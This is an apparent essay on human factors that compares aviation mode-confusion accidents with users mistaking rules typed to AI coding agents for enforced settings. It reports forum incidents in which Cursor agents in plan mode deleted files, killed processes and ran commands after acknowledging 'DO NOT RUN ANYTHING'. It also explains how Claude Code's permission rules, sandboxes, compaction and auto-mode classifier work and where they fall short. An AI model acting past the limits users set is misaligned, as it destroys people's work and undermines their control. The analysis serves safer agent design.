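The new label appeared on the flight displays with a green box around it for ten seconds. None of the three pilots in the cockpit remembered seeing it. It appeared half a second after the instructor said "flight director", the name of a guidance display, and a second before the trainee replied "check". William Bramble, who led the human performance investigation, explained in AeroSafety World that the crew's expectations influenced where they looked. They believed the autothrottle was controlling speed, and they were busy with a steep approach. The instructor took about 17 seconds to detect the low airspeed, and the trainee took at least 24. The speed fell to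 about 103 knots, when it should have been 137.

Noticing the "HOLD" label would have helped the trainee only if he had known what it meant for speed, and he may not have. He told investigators that it was irrelevant whether he had selected flight level change, because he was flying by hand and the autothrottle was always working. The nine pilots in the 747 study who looked at "VNAV ALT" without acting on it may have lacked the same kind of knowledge.

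The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) attributes the loss of speed control to the pilot's "faulty mental model" of the automation. It has more evidence for this than the other three investigations had for their crews' beliefs, because the pilot described his model himself, the recorders show what the automation did, and others at the airline shared the misunderstanding. When Asiana instructor captains were asked about a similar sequence of actions, one wrongly predicted that the thrust levers would advance again once the pilot let go, another did not know which mode the autothrottle would be in, and two answered correctly. NTSB board member Robert Sumwalt pointed to a government test pilot with 500 hours on the 777 who had been alarmed in 2010 when a Boeing 787, which has much the same logic, did not hold its speed.

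A ground instructor said he had warned a class that included the trainee about this exception. The instructor called it an "anomaly", although the system was working as designed. If the trainee heard the warning but did not connect it with his approach, his belief is another example of inert knowledge.

Boeing rejected the NTSB's suggestion that the complexity of its automation was a factor, and Digital Journal quotes the company as saying that all the airplane's systems "performed as designed". This was true of the autothrottle, but it does not contradict a finding about how the pilots thought the autothrottle was designed to work.

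### What accident reports can establish

Investigators can usually establish what the automation did from recorder data, but they have to infer what the crew believed. In three of these accidents, neither pilot survived to confirm or correct the inference. Interviews help, but memory after a crash is unreliable. Both Asiana pilots said the instructor had followed the airline's usual practice of switching off both flight directors before turning his own back on, but the recorder shows that he switched off only the trainee's. If both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed.

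Investigators also know how the flight ended, so they know which instrument the crew should have been looking at. The French commission warned that its analysis drew on an understanding of events that "may differ substantially" from the one prevailing at the time, and that using the report for anything but preventing accidents could lead to wrong interpretations. The Asiana findings show how hindsight can mislead. The crew should have abandoned the approach at 500 feet, but the NTSB called their decision to continue "not unusual", citing industry statistics that about 97 per cent of unstable approaches continue to a landing. The same decision looks reckless in a report about a crash.

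Silva and Hansman (2016), in *Divergence Between the Human State Assumption and Actual Aircraft System State*, analysed eleven accident cases involving mode confusion, eight of them with the autothrottle. They traced how a failure in handling information could leave a crew with a wrong assumption about the aircraft's state, a mismatch they called divergence. This is more specific than "lost mode awareness", but it cannot show how dangerous a wrong belief usually is, because they counted a mismatch as divergence only if it was serious enough to affect the outcome, which excluded harmless confusion.

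We do not know how often crews were equally confused and landed safely. Boeing defended its automation by citing more than 55 million safe landings, but that figure includes both pilots who understood the autothrottle and pilots who never needed to. There is a partial count for the Korean error, because ICAO reviewed other flights on which crews had failed to notice that the autopilot was in heading mode. Most had strayed less than 60 nautical miles, but one, in May 1983, was 250 miles off course. On another 747 that September, nobody noticed the error for about two hours, until the flight engineer asked where they were. The review covered only recorded incidents, and a crew who found the switch in the wrong position after ten minutes and corrected it would probably not have reported it.

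## What changes in an AI agent when a user states a rule?

ICAO could establish that Korean Air Lines 007 had flown in heading mode because heading mode was a definite state of the autopilot, and the recorders held traces of it. A rule that a user types to an AI agent may not change any such state. Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy up a project folder and adds, "do not delete anything until I approve". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a useful example because its documentation covers most of what happens to that instruction.

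### From sentence to tool call

The harness adds the user's rule to the conversation and sends the whole text to the model, along with the system prompt and any instruction files. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes an action, the harness carries it out and feeds the result back, and the model proposes the next one. The model therefore processes the rule again at every step, as one sentence among what may be thousands. Its next output, such as a question for the user or a command to remove a folder, depends on all of that text.

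If the model produces a command, the harness checks it before running it. According to Anthropic, the checks start with hooks, small programs the user has set to run at fixed points, and the harness applies its deny and ask rules even if a hook approves the command. These rules are settings that the harness enforces, and Anthropic warns that instructions in a prompt "don't change what Claude Code allows". The typed sentence makes the model less likely to propose a deletion. If the model proposes one anyway, the harness treats it as it would have without the sentence, except in auto mode, where a second model also reads what the user has typed.

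### While the model can still read the rule

The rule competes with other text. The task of tidying up suggests deletion, and an instruction file may tell the agent to clear out old build folders. Anthropic warns that Claude may pick arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions, and neither a user's personal instruction file nor the project's file overrides the other. In auto mode, the harness also encourages the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

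*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) measured how some of these conditions affect whether an agent follows a simple rule. McMillan ran Claude Code 1,650 times on two codebases. Except in the control sessions, the agent received an instruction file with a rule to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". A program checked 16,050 functions for the comment. None of the 1,669 functions from the control sessions contained it, so wherever it appeared, the instruction had caused it.

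McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the instruction within it, the number of other instruction files, and whether one of those contradicted the instruction. None of the four had a detectable effect on compliance, which was 60 per cent with the shortest file and 64 per cent with the longest. A Bayesian analysis gave positive evidence that length and contradiction had no effect in the range tested. For position and the number of files, the study could only rule out differences of more than about six percentage points.

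This is evidence against Anthropic's advice to keep instruction files under 200 lines because longer ones reduce adherence. It is weaker evidence against the warning about contradictions, because the second file asked in general terms for no comments inside functions, and a model could treat the specific "@tracked" instruction as an exception. McMillan accepts that a more direct contradiction might have had an effect.

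The coding task affected compliance much more. The agent complied 84 per cent of the time when it built a button and 45 per cent when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell during a session, with each additional function lowering the odds of compliance by 5.6 per cent on average. If the decline were steady, an agent that followed a rule 65 per cent of the time at the start would follow it about 51 per cent of the time ten functions later. But the decline was uneven. One of the three longer tasks showed no overall fall, while in another the odds dropped by 17 per cent per function.

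In about two thirds of the runs with an instruction file, the agent left out the required comment at least once. The first omission typically came at the fourth function, and the agent followed the rule in 55 per cent of the functions after that. A user who found the comment in the first three functions would have learned little about whether the tenth had it. The agent's explicit acknowledgement of the instruction was not much better as evidence, since 72 per cent of functions complied in the runs where it gave one, against 63 per cent in the other runs.

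McMillan noticed the decline only while analysing the data, and asks for independent replication. Each session also consisted of a single prompt, unlike ordinary use. The models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, are no longer the latest. Compliance with a harmless comment may also not predict compliance with a rule about deleting files very well. A model might give such a rule more weight, or less if the task seems to call for deletions.

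### After the rule has left the context window

In a long session, the rule can disappear. As the context window fills, Claude Code automatically compacts the conversation into a summary. Anthropic explains that users who start compaction manually can specify what the summary should keep, whereas automatic compaction relies on a guess about what is important. The sentence about deletions may or may not survive in the summary. The project's main instruction file is safer because the harness reloads it from disk after compaction. Rules that apply only to a particular folder or file type return when the agent next opens a matching file.

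Anthropic lists giving a rule only in conversation as one reason it can seem lost after compaction, and suggests moving the rule to the instruction file. Summer Yue's account of her inbox describes the same process in a different agent. Recent Claude models can read up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, which postpones compaction but doesn't change how it works. The delay could make the loss more surprising, because the user will have seen the agent follow the rule for longer.

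Each new session begins with a fresh context window, so a rule typed in one session has no effect in the next unless it was saved. When a user asks Claude to remember an instruction, Claude writes a note, and the harness loads up to the first 200 lines of an index of these notes at the start of each session. Claude opens the more detailed notes only if it needs them. Anthropic describes both the notes and the instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration".

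An agent can also hand part of a job to a sub-agent, which works in its own context window. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, each sub-agent starts without the conversation history. It receives a rule stated in the chat only if the main agent includes that rule in the task. Two of the built-in sub-agents, Explore and Plan, also start without the instruction files, to keep research fast and cheap. But Anthropic says that every built-in sub-agent inherits the main conversation's permission rules. A permission setting therefore applies to these sub-agents even though a rule stated in the chat may not reach them.

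### The same rule as an enforced setting

A user can make the harness ask before deletions by adding an ask rule for deletion commands to the settings. According to Anthropic, such a rule always forces a prompt, even in auto mode. A deny rule blocks the matching command in every mode. The harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so an ask or allow rule cannot create an exception to a broader deny rule. These rules are not part of the conversation, so compaction cannot remove them.

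In other ways an ask rule covers less than the sentence. The user cares whether files disappear, but the rule matches the text of a command. Files can disappear without anything that looks like a deletion command, for instance when a program the agent runs overwrites them. Anthropic cautions that a command rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" it names. The rule also doesn't distinguish an old log from the only copy of something valuable.

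"Until I approve" is also hard to express. The user probably means one decision after seeing a list, but an ask rule produces a prompt for each matching command. After forty prompts, the user may stop reading them. Lecture slides from UT Austin on agent permissions attribute this "prompt fatigue" to how users configure approvals.

The slides distinguish when an agent must ask for approval from what it can access. A sandbox limits access by having the operating system restrict which files and network addresses a command can reach. A University of Vermont support page notes that these limits hold regardless of what the command does. If the sandbox makes an archive folder read-only, no command can delete its contents. Inside folders where the agent may write, however, the sandbox permits any deletion without requiring approval.

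Restricted credentials have a similar effect on other systems. An agent with permission to read mail but not delete it cannot empty the inbox, however the model interprets its instructions. It also cannot delete mail the user wants gone, so the user has to delete it or grant the permission later.

### A second model that reads the rule

The distinction between stated rules and enforced settings has recently become less clear in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026. Auto mode has since become the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. In this mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews many of the agent's actions before the harness runs them.

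The classifier reads the user's messages and treats boundaries stated in them as reasons to block an action. Anthropic's example is "wait until I review before deploying". A boundary applies until the user lifts it in a later message, even if the agent's model concludes that the condition has been met. The effect of a typed rule therefore depends on the permission mode. The table shows what happens to an ordinary command to delete a project file if the user has typed "do not delete anything until I approve" but has added no ask or deny rules.

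| Permission mode | What the harness does with the command | What the typed sentence contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Asks the user | Little, since the harness asks anyway |
| Accept edits | Runs common deletion commands inside the working folder | The only protection, through the main model |
| Auto | Sends the command to the classifier | A reason for the classifier to block, while the sentence is still in the conversation |
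| Bypass permissions | Runs it at once, apart from a few especially dangerous removals | The only protection, through the main model |

At each check, the classifier looks in the conversation for boundaries the user has stated. Anthropic says these boundaries "are not stored as rules", so compaction can remove them. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a hard guarantee. The classifier skips ordinary edits to files in the working folder, so an instruction such as "do not change the report" would seem to depend on the main model alone, though Anthropic does not discuss this case.

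Auto mode also handles approval differently from what the user's rule suggests. When the classifier blocks a deletion, the user gets a notification instead of a question and can approve the action from a list. The harness goes back to asking only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. The user can also lift a block by typing a message, which must name the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. This approval normally covers one action. The status bar shows "auto mode on" throughout, whether or not the conversation still contains the rule.

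### Plan modes that rested on text

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent studies the code and proposes changes without making them. The user switches it on with a key or a menu, and the screen shows that it is on. To a user, this looks like an enforced setting.

The programmer Armin Ronacher used Claude Code heavily, but not its plan mode, which he had assumed made the tools read-only. He examined the implementation in December 2025. Ronacher (2025), in *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, reports that the harness added a short prompt with an instruction not to edit anything except the plan, followed by recurring reminders. The editing tools were still available, and he could find no other enforcement.

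Around the same time, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, were reporting that its plan mode did not stop the agent from editing files. Cursor's documentation page, *Plan Mode*, describes how the agent researches, asks questions and writes a plan, which the user then clicks to build. It does not explain what prevents the agent from editing before the user clicks.

The most serious complaint on Cursor's forum is *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, about a session on 8 December 2025. The user had asked the agent to deal with stuck processes on a remote machine. The agent deleted files, killed unrelated processes and left the code repository in disarray. According to the user, most of this happened in plan mode. When the user told the agent "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", it acknowledged the instruction and then ran commands to kill processes. A staff member called the problem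 "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" and asked for request records and confirmation that the plan indicator had been on at the time. The thread closed without either. The agent also wrote the thread's detailed account, at the user's request, so the explanations in it of the agent's behaviour are only generated text.

A later report, *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed*, reproduces the reminder the harness gave the model during planning. The reminder told the model not to make edits "until explicitly instructed", but also to go ahead if the user wanted it to start executing the plan. So the model had to decide whether the user had approved.

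This could explain why short, ambiguous replies led agents to start work. In *Cursor started plan implementation and editing files without leaving Plan mode*, the agent asked a user whether to add some findings to the plan. The user answered "Do it", and the agent began changing the code while the screen still showed a Build button and a list of unfinished tasks. Paul_Baumgarten's *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* describes the same behavior after he said "let's use it" about a heading. He wrote that he "was surprised that edits were possible at all in Plan mode."

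In other cases the mode seems to have changed without a command. The user in *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* came back to his desk to find that the agent had carried out an unapproved plan and created almost 50 files. The user who posted the reminder text also watched the orange Plan button turn into a grey Agent label during an edit, although he had touched nothing. He thought a hidden switch was turning plan mode off, but staff had at first said that the mode's limits did not always apply. The two faults would look much the same to anyone not watching the button. In that user's earlier session, one attempt to alter a deployed file failed only because the agent lacked the required administrator password.

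Cursor's staff repeatedly gave advice that would make little sense if the harness enforced plan mode's limits. In Carlos_Pineiro's *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, from March 2026, one of them recommended starting a fresh chat because "the mode constraint is more reliable at the start of a new session". In *Plan mode triggers code changes*, after the user had tried a new chat without success, staff acknowledged that the mode did not reliably keep to its read-only limits, "especially in longer conversations". Models can follow instructions less reliably as a conversation grows, but there is no obvious reason for a check in the harness to weaken. In another thread, *'Plan' mode is not respected by the Agent*, staff endorsed a workaround from other users, who reinforced what looked like a setting by writing a standing rule that told the agent not to edit files in plan mode.

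These complaints come from people who were angry enough to post, and several appear to be from the same user. They don't measure how often plan mode failed, but they are consistent with one another and with the staff replies about what the mode depended on.

### How plan modes work now

Cursor's staff wrote in the March 2026 threads that updates had fixed both the unwanted edits and the misread phrases. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Arya_Bhatt asked for limits at system level instead of instructions to the model. Staff wrote in an undated reply that plan mode "will only edit Markdown files" (plain-text documents). That sounds like a limit in the harness, but staff did not describe the mechanism or mention commands.

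Claude Code has changed too. Anthropic now documents that edits stay blocked until the user approves the plan. Claude Code either sends shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) to the classifier or prompts the user to approve any outside a built-in read-only set. The one exception is terminal sessions in which the user has made bypass-permissions mode available.

Plan modes in other products block different actions. Google's plan mode restricts its Gemini agent to a subset of its tools (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026, *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*). According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the agent cannot change files, run state-changing commands or change databases while planning, and the user has to confirm any mode switch it proposes. xAI documents a narrower limit. Its harness rejects edits to anything except the plan file, but the restriction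 does not cover everything else the agent can run, or its sub-agents.

A user who learns what plan mode guarantees in one of these products can therefore be wrong about what it guarantees in another, or in a later version of the same one. Similarly, the trainee on Asiana 214 expected the 777's autothrottle to protect him as the A320's systems had.

Even an enforced plan mode can depend on the user knowing the state of the interface. In Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab normally switches to the next permission mode, which takes the user out of plan mode. But when Claude Code is showing a finished plan for approval, the same keys approve the plan and the agent starts editing. Anthropic's documentation tells users to press Escape first if they want to leave plan mode without approving the plan.

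## Is mistaking a stated rule for a setting a form of mode confusion?

Someone who presses Shift+Tab in Claude Code to leave plan mode, and approves the plan instead, has made an ordinary mode error. The keys have two meanings and the user had the wrong one in mind. A typed rule is a harder case, because the harness may have no state that corresponds to it. Human factors researchers check such cases by drawing the machine and the user's idea of the machine as two diagrams and looking for places where they differ.

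### Running two diagrams together

*Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction* (Degani, Heymann and colleagues, 2000) applies this method to an airliner's autopilot. The researchers asked whether four things fit together: how the machine behaves, what the operator is trying to do with it, how the operator thinks it behaves, and what the interface shows. They drew the machine as a state diagram, with arrows for the events that move it from one state to another. The operator's model of the machine is a second diagram, which researchers can draw from manuals and training.

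The operator's diagram can be simpler than the machine's without being wrong. In their smallest example, one action takes a machine from its starting state to its final state by one of two routes, and a condition inside the machine determines which. An operator who only wants to reach the final state can ignore the condition, but one who needs a particular route has to know the condition exists and see whether it holds before acting. So a model can be good enough for one task and not for another, and even a good model is little help if the display doesn't show the condition.

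The analyst compares the diagrams by running them together, so that each event moves both at once, and looking for combinations that should not occur. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, report that Degani and Heymann search for three kinds. In an error state, the operator's model is in one mode and the machine is in another. In an augmenting state, the operator's model includes a mode change that the machine cannot make. In a blocking state, the machine can make a mode change that the operator's model leaves out.

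The autopilot had a trap of this sort. When an aircraft nears the altitude the pilot has set, the autopilot starts to level off by itself. If the pilot dials in a different altitude while the aircraft is levelling off, the result depends on the altitude at which the levelling-off began. A new setting beyond that altitude becomes the new target, but a setting short of it makes the aircraft climb or descend with no altitude limit. Degani and colleagues list what the pilot can read from the panel and display, and the list does not include the altitude at which the levelling-off began.

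*Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, by Barshi, Degani and colleagues, applied formal models to the two crashes that led regulators to ground the aircraft. On the older 737, pulling back the control column stopped the electric motor that was trimming the nose down. On the MAX, pulling back did not stop the motor if a new automatic system called MCAS was driving it, and nothing in the cockpit showed which system was driving it. A pilot with a good mental model of the older aircraft could therefore be unable to predict how the MAX would behave. Because the analysis came after the crashes, it shows that the method can locate a known fault, but not that it would have found the fault beforehand.

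### The typed rule as a state diagram

The same procedure works for an instruction to an agent. In an invented example, the user's model of the agent has two states, "free to act" and "ask first". In this model, typing "do not delete anything until I approve" moves the agent to "ask first", typing "go ahead" moves it back, and nothing else changes the state.

The machine itself requires two diagrams, one for the permission setting and one for the context window. The permission setting is either open or set to ask before deletions, and typing the rule does not change it. The context window either holds the rule or does not. Typing the rule puts it there, and compaction can remove it. If the setting is on ask, the harness requests approval for every deletion command it recognises, whether or not the context holds the rule. If the setting is open and the context holds the rule, the model usually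 asks but sometimes does not. If the setting is open and the rule has gone, the model has no instruction to ask.

| Step | What happens | User's model | Permission setting | Rule in context? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session begins | Free to act | Open | No |
| 2 | The user types the rule and the agent promises to check first | Ask first | Open | Yes |
| 3 | The agent asks before deleting a log file | Ask first | Open | Yes |
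| 4 | A long file listing fills the context window and compaction drops the rule | Ask first | Open | No |
| 5 | The agent deletes a folder without asking | Ask first, until the user notices | Open | No |

From step 4, the user's diagram and the machine's differ on what will happen at the next deletion, but the user sees nothing unusual until step 5. Bredereke and Lankenau show the same delay with an abstract machine that has four modes and a user whose mental model has three. After the second input, the model no longer matches the machine, but the outputs keep matching the user's expectations until the fourth.

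On a stricter reading, the trouble starts at step 2. The user's mental model has changed mode but the permission setting has not, so the model contains a transition that the machine lacks. Whether this amounts to confusion depends on what the user expects. Bredereke and Lankenau treat the mental model as a specification, which the machine violates by doing something the model rules out or failing to do something it requires. If users are aware that they don't know what will happen, any outcome is compatible with their model.

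Two people can therefore type the same sentence to the same agent, and only one of them might be confused. One thinks the agent will ask, while the other thinks it will probably ask as long as the rule is still in its context. The second person understands the mode but is taking a risk.

People can easily underestimate that risk. Suppose the rule stays in the context window and the agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking it each time a deletion comes up. The chance of at least one lapse in 50 opportunities is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5 per cent. If compaction removes the rule after the fortieth opportunity, and the chance of an unapproved deletion then rises to 20 per cent each time, the chance of at least one lapse across all 50 is about 93 per cent. These rates are made up, and real lapses are probably not independent, since McMillan found that agents left out a required comment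 more often as a session went on.

A trial run without lapses does little to distinguish a stated rule from an enforced setting. At the 1 per cent lapse rate, a user relying on a stated rwould see no lapse in 20 opportunities about 82 per cent of the time, and a user with an enforced setting would see none either. Even after 50 successes in a row, the lapse rate could still be nearly 6 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent confidence standard.

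### When the user's model is right

Someone could know all of this and still lose track of the mode. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe how this happened to Degani one rainy night. He had set his car's cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for some ten miles, forgetting that the cruise control was still engaged. Nothing on the dashboard showed that it was. On the exit ramp he let the car slow down, and just below 40 the cruise control started accelerating it. He lost control as the car sped into an intersection, which happened to be empty.

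Andre and Degani point out that a driver with a complete and accurate model of the system, but no memory of setting the speed, could not have predicted this. The controls looked the same whether the cruise control was ready to take over or merely switched on. They think the display should show which state it is in, so that drivers don't have to remember.

Steps 3 and 4 of the example have the same problem. A user who understands compaction perfectly cannot tell from the chat whether the rule has survived. Even a notice that compaction had happened would not be enough, because the summary might have kept the rule. Degani and colleagues would call this user's model adequate and the interface inadequate. That may describe Summer Yue most fairly, since she presumably knew how context windows work. It does not excuse her error about the permission setting, which she could have looked up.

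### Which accidents it resembles

The wrong beliefs a user can hold about a typed rule most resemble two of those behind the four accidents. A user who thinks the rule has switched on an approval step is like the Korean Air Lines crew, who behaved as if the navigation system was steering when that mode had never engaged. A user who knows the rule is only text, but expects it to hold for the whole session, is more like the trainee on Asiana 214, who knew the autothrottle was on but misunderstood what it would do.

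The match with Strasbourg is looser. The same number meant an angle in one mode and a rate of descent in the other, and a typed rule likewise has different effects in different permission modes. But at Strasbourg the mode changed what the entry meant, whereas in Claude Code it changes how much protection the rule provides. At Nagoya, nobody meant to select go-around mode. That resembles the reports of Cursor leaving plan mode by itself, but not the case of the typed rule.

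Unlike the four accidents, another aviation case resembles compaction, in which an operator sets a limit and later loses it. Bredereke and Lankenau recount an incident in which the captain of an MD-88 airliner set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. When he adjusted the vertical speed, he unknowingly disarmed that function, and the aircraft climbed through the limit. The captain's own action cancelled the limit, whereas compaction can happen while the user is away, so the agent's user has even less reason to check.

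### Saying a thing and making it so

Plain language makes it easy to believe that a stated rule has changed a setting. In *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985) explain the gulfs of execution and evaluation partly through semantic distance, the gap between what a person means and what they can express to a machine. They ask whether users can say what they want at all, and whether they can say it concisely. A typed rule passes both tests, so the gulf of execution seems to have closed, even though the rule changes only the context.

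On the evaluation side, they give the example of someone who wants to control how fast the water in a tank is rising, when the gauge shows only the current level. The person can work out the rate, but only by watching the gauge. The user of an agent is worse off, because they want to know whether the agent will ask next time and can't work that out from a chat that shows only that it asked last time.

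Hutchins and colleagues distinguished two styles of interface, the model world, which the user acts on directly, and the conversation. An approval switch is a very small example of the first, and a typed rule belongs to the second.

Hutchins (1987), in *Metaphors for Interface Design*, added a possibility that fits the typed rule better. The philosopher John Searle had pointed out that some utterances, such as "I resign" and "You're fired", make themselves true. Hutchins noticed that users could think of computer commands in the same way. A person who types "delete foo" may be ordering an unseen assistant to delete a file called foo, or declaring foo deleted. He thought that practised users of the vi text editor had stopped treating "dw" as an instruction to delete a word and had come to treat it as a spell that made the word disappear.

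"Ask me before you delete anything" can likewise be read as an order, which the agent may or may not carry out, or as a declaration, which puts the agent into ask-first mode because the user said it. A user who understands it as a declaration has the two-state model in the example.

Hutchins thought the declaration metaphor "half works". For it to work fully, the user's words must act directly on the system, and the system must make it impossible to say anything that cannot take effect. Command lines failed the second condition, because users could mistype a command and get a message such as "Command not found". The message broke the illusion, but it also showed users that their words had done nothing. A chat box accepts a declaration of any mode, even one that does not exist, and the agent usually responds with a polite promise to comply instead of an error message that would correct the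 user.

Researchers have since described a gap specific to language models, which Subramonyam and colleagues (2024) call the gulf of envisioning. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) credit them with the idea in *HumanAgencyBench*, and note that much of the challenge of getting a goal into a system now lies in "envisioning" how the system will interpret a prompt.

For a typed rule, part of this gulf is about what the words cover. The user has to foresee whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it, and whether approving one batch also approves the next. Better wording helps with this, and so does an agent that asks. The other part is about what kind of effect the words will have. Rewording does not help with that, because "do not delete anything until I approve" looks equally clear to a user who thinks it changes a setting and to one who thinks it changes a text. Sturgeon and colleagues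 test whether assistants ask for crucial information missing from a request. This request has nothing obvious missing, so an agent could score well on their test and still miss the misunderstanding.

### If there is no mode to be confused about

A pilot who doesn't realize the autopilot is in heading mode is wrong about a mode that exists. An agent with open permissions and a rule in its context to ask first has no ask-first mode, so it may seem odd to say that the user is confused about one.

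The machine is best understood as having a mode, though not the one the user is thinking of. The permission setting determines what the harness does with a deletion command. It was set to open throughout the example, while the user acted as if it were set to ask. Even if the user had never heard of the setting, this would still be mode confusion, since the abstract user who knew only three of the four modes had never heard of the missing one either.

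Bredereke and Lankenau say that a mode confusion occurs when a system's observed behaviour does not match the user's mental model of it. Their definition excludes the system's internal states because users cannot see them, so on this view it does not matter whether the software has an ask-first state.

That answer is too broad. Someone whose printer jams has also seen behaviour that their mental model did not predict, and nobody would call that mode confusion. Stretching the word "mode" is also too broad. Bredereke and Lankenau quote an early definition by the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, in which a mode is variable information in the system that affects the meaning of what the user sees and does. The context window fits this definition, but then every new sentence creates a new mode, and no user could learn them all.

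It is therefore safer to base the classification on the permission setting, though this excludes some similar errors. The user of an agent with no approval setting can be just as wrong, with equally bad results, but "mode confusion" is the wrong name for a faulty mental model of a machine that lacks the relevant modes.

### A belief that is partly true

Users are right to expect that typing a rule will change what an agent does. McMillan's agents never wrote the required comment without the instruction, but wrote it most of the time when they were given it.

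Pilots' wrong beliefs were often partly true as well. The 777's autothrottle did maintain speed in most situations, so the trainee could fly with a faulty mental model without finding out. A belief that is usually right is harder to unlearn than one that fails at once, so partial truth is no reason to expect less confusion.

The exceptions differ, though. An instructor could list the conditions under which the autothrottle failed to hold speed. Degani and colleagues' method assumes a deterministic machine, one that has a single possible response to each event in each state. An agent does not look deterministic to its user. With the same rule still in its context window, it may ask a question on one occasion and delete something on the next, and no transition in a state diagram distinguishes the two cases.

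The method can therefore represent the setting that never changed and the rule that compaction removed, because both are definite facts about the machine's state. It cannot represent the agent failing to follow a rule that is still in its context. Someone who knows the rule is only text but relies on it too heavily has misjudged how reliable the agent is. That error belongs to the study of trust in automation, which covers whether people rely on a machine more than its record justifies. Yue called her mistake overconfidence, which fits this kind of error better than it fits mode confusion, though her case may well involve both.

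### An employee who agreed to a rule

Perhaps the user thinks of the assistant as someone who made a promise, not as a machine. They told it to check before deleting anything, and it agreed, so when the files disappear they think the promise was broken. In that case, saying they were wrong about the mode would attribute to them a belief they never had, as accident investigators can do with a crew that died.

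Johnson and Roberts discuss the Xerox Star, an early office computer with a graphical screen, in their article *Direct manipulation*. They observe that direct-manipulation interfaces encourage people to think of a system as a tool, while natural-language interfaces encourage them to think of it as an assistant, agent or coworker. Similarly, Woods and Sarter quote a joke definition of an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user has to think of it as "a quirky, but powerful, person".

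A person who pictures the agent as an employee still has a mental model and uses it to predict what the agent will do. A human assistant who accepts a rule in the morning still knows it in the afternoon, even after reading many emails, and would tell a colleague who was helping. Woods and Sarter add that in a well-coordinated team, the person doing the work comments when it becomes unusually difficult. An agent can lose the rule halfway through a task, its sub-agents may never receive it, and its messages may look the same before and after. Drawn as a diagram, the employee model has the same two states as the settings model and also lacks a transition for compaction. Sarter and Woods suspected that some of their pilots were also treating the flight management system as a colleague, and those pilots still lost track of modes.

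The two models lead users to act differently. People who think in settings may look for a setting once something goes wrong, while people who think of an employee are more likely to repeat the rule in capital letters. The employee model also allows for forgetfulness, so users who hold it may be a little more watchful. This objection is the hardest to answer by argument, because it depends on what users believe.

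This is hard to find out. In their workshop proposal, *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2027) warn that researchers study mental models through interviews, drawings, prediction tests and other methods that rest on different assumptions, which makes the results hard to compare. They also give the example of a developer who believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in ".gitignore", a list of files for version-control software to skip, and so may send sensitive data to an outside company. This hypothetical developer mistakes a text file for a barrier, which shows that people can make this kind of error without thinking of the agent as a colleague.

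### Untrained users and open-ended tasks

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 incidents in which agents failed the people who used or encountered them. They draw on aviation research on mode error and automation surprise to explain why such failures go unnoticed. They caution that this research studied trained operators of automation with fixed functions, whereas ordinary people now delegate open-ended tasks in their own words.

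Lack of training is the weaker half of this objection. Andre and Degani wrote about everyday products, including a universal remote control. Someone presses the button for the video recorder, starts a film, and then tries to mute the television when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because the remote is still sending commands to the recorder. No one trains for this, and Degani's years of studying modes did not help him with his own car. If anything, agent users should be more prone to wrong mental models than pilots, who have manuals, instructors and regular checks.

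Wang and colleagues also write that the trouble in the older research was a display that someone could re-read, whereas an agent has already acted on a person's files or accounts. This contrast understates the danger in aviation. The crew at Strasbourg could in principle have re-read the panel, but the aircraft was already descending.

A more serious difficulty for the comparison with pilots is that an agent's task is open-ended. Degani and colleagues assume that someone can specify the operator's task formally. Bredereke and Lankenau assume general agreement about which events matter, noting that pilots and cockpit designers do not argue over whether a sign lighting up matters for flying the aircraft. "Ask me before you delete anything" nearly meets these conditions, apart from disputes over what counts as deleting. "Be careful with my files" does not, because nobody could define the state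 the user wants and no setting could enforce it. The comparison works best for rules that a programmer could have built into the harness, and weakens as instructions get vaguer.

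## What do the human factors findings predict about these users?

Research on pilots and plant operators supports six predictions about people who type rules such as "ask me before you delete anything". These older studies did not involve AI agents, so the predictions are inferences. One recent experiment with coding agents is directly relevant to several of them.

The predictions concern the kind of error users will make, not how often. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, call researchers' ability to predict the timing and number of errors "very weak" but say they can often predict the kind well. They describe how investigators of military crashes in 1947 blamed the pilots, until the researchers Fitts and Jones found that pilots quite often misread instruments or operated the wrong control because of how designers had laid them out.

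Prediction 2, that users do not notice when a rule stops working, is the strongest because it depends more on how agents are built than on the cockpit analogy. Laboratory experiments support Prediction 6, about reliability and monitoring. Prediction 4, about what surprised users do first, depends most on the analogy.

### 1. Users infer a lasting setting from a few obeyed instructions, and rarely test it

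*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how operators in industrial process control learn to run a plant without explicit training. They form ideas about how the process might behave and try strategies based on them. This knowledge develops only through use and feedback.

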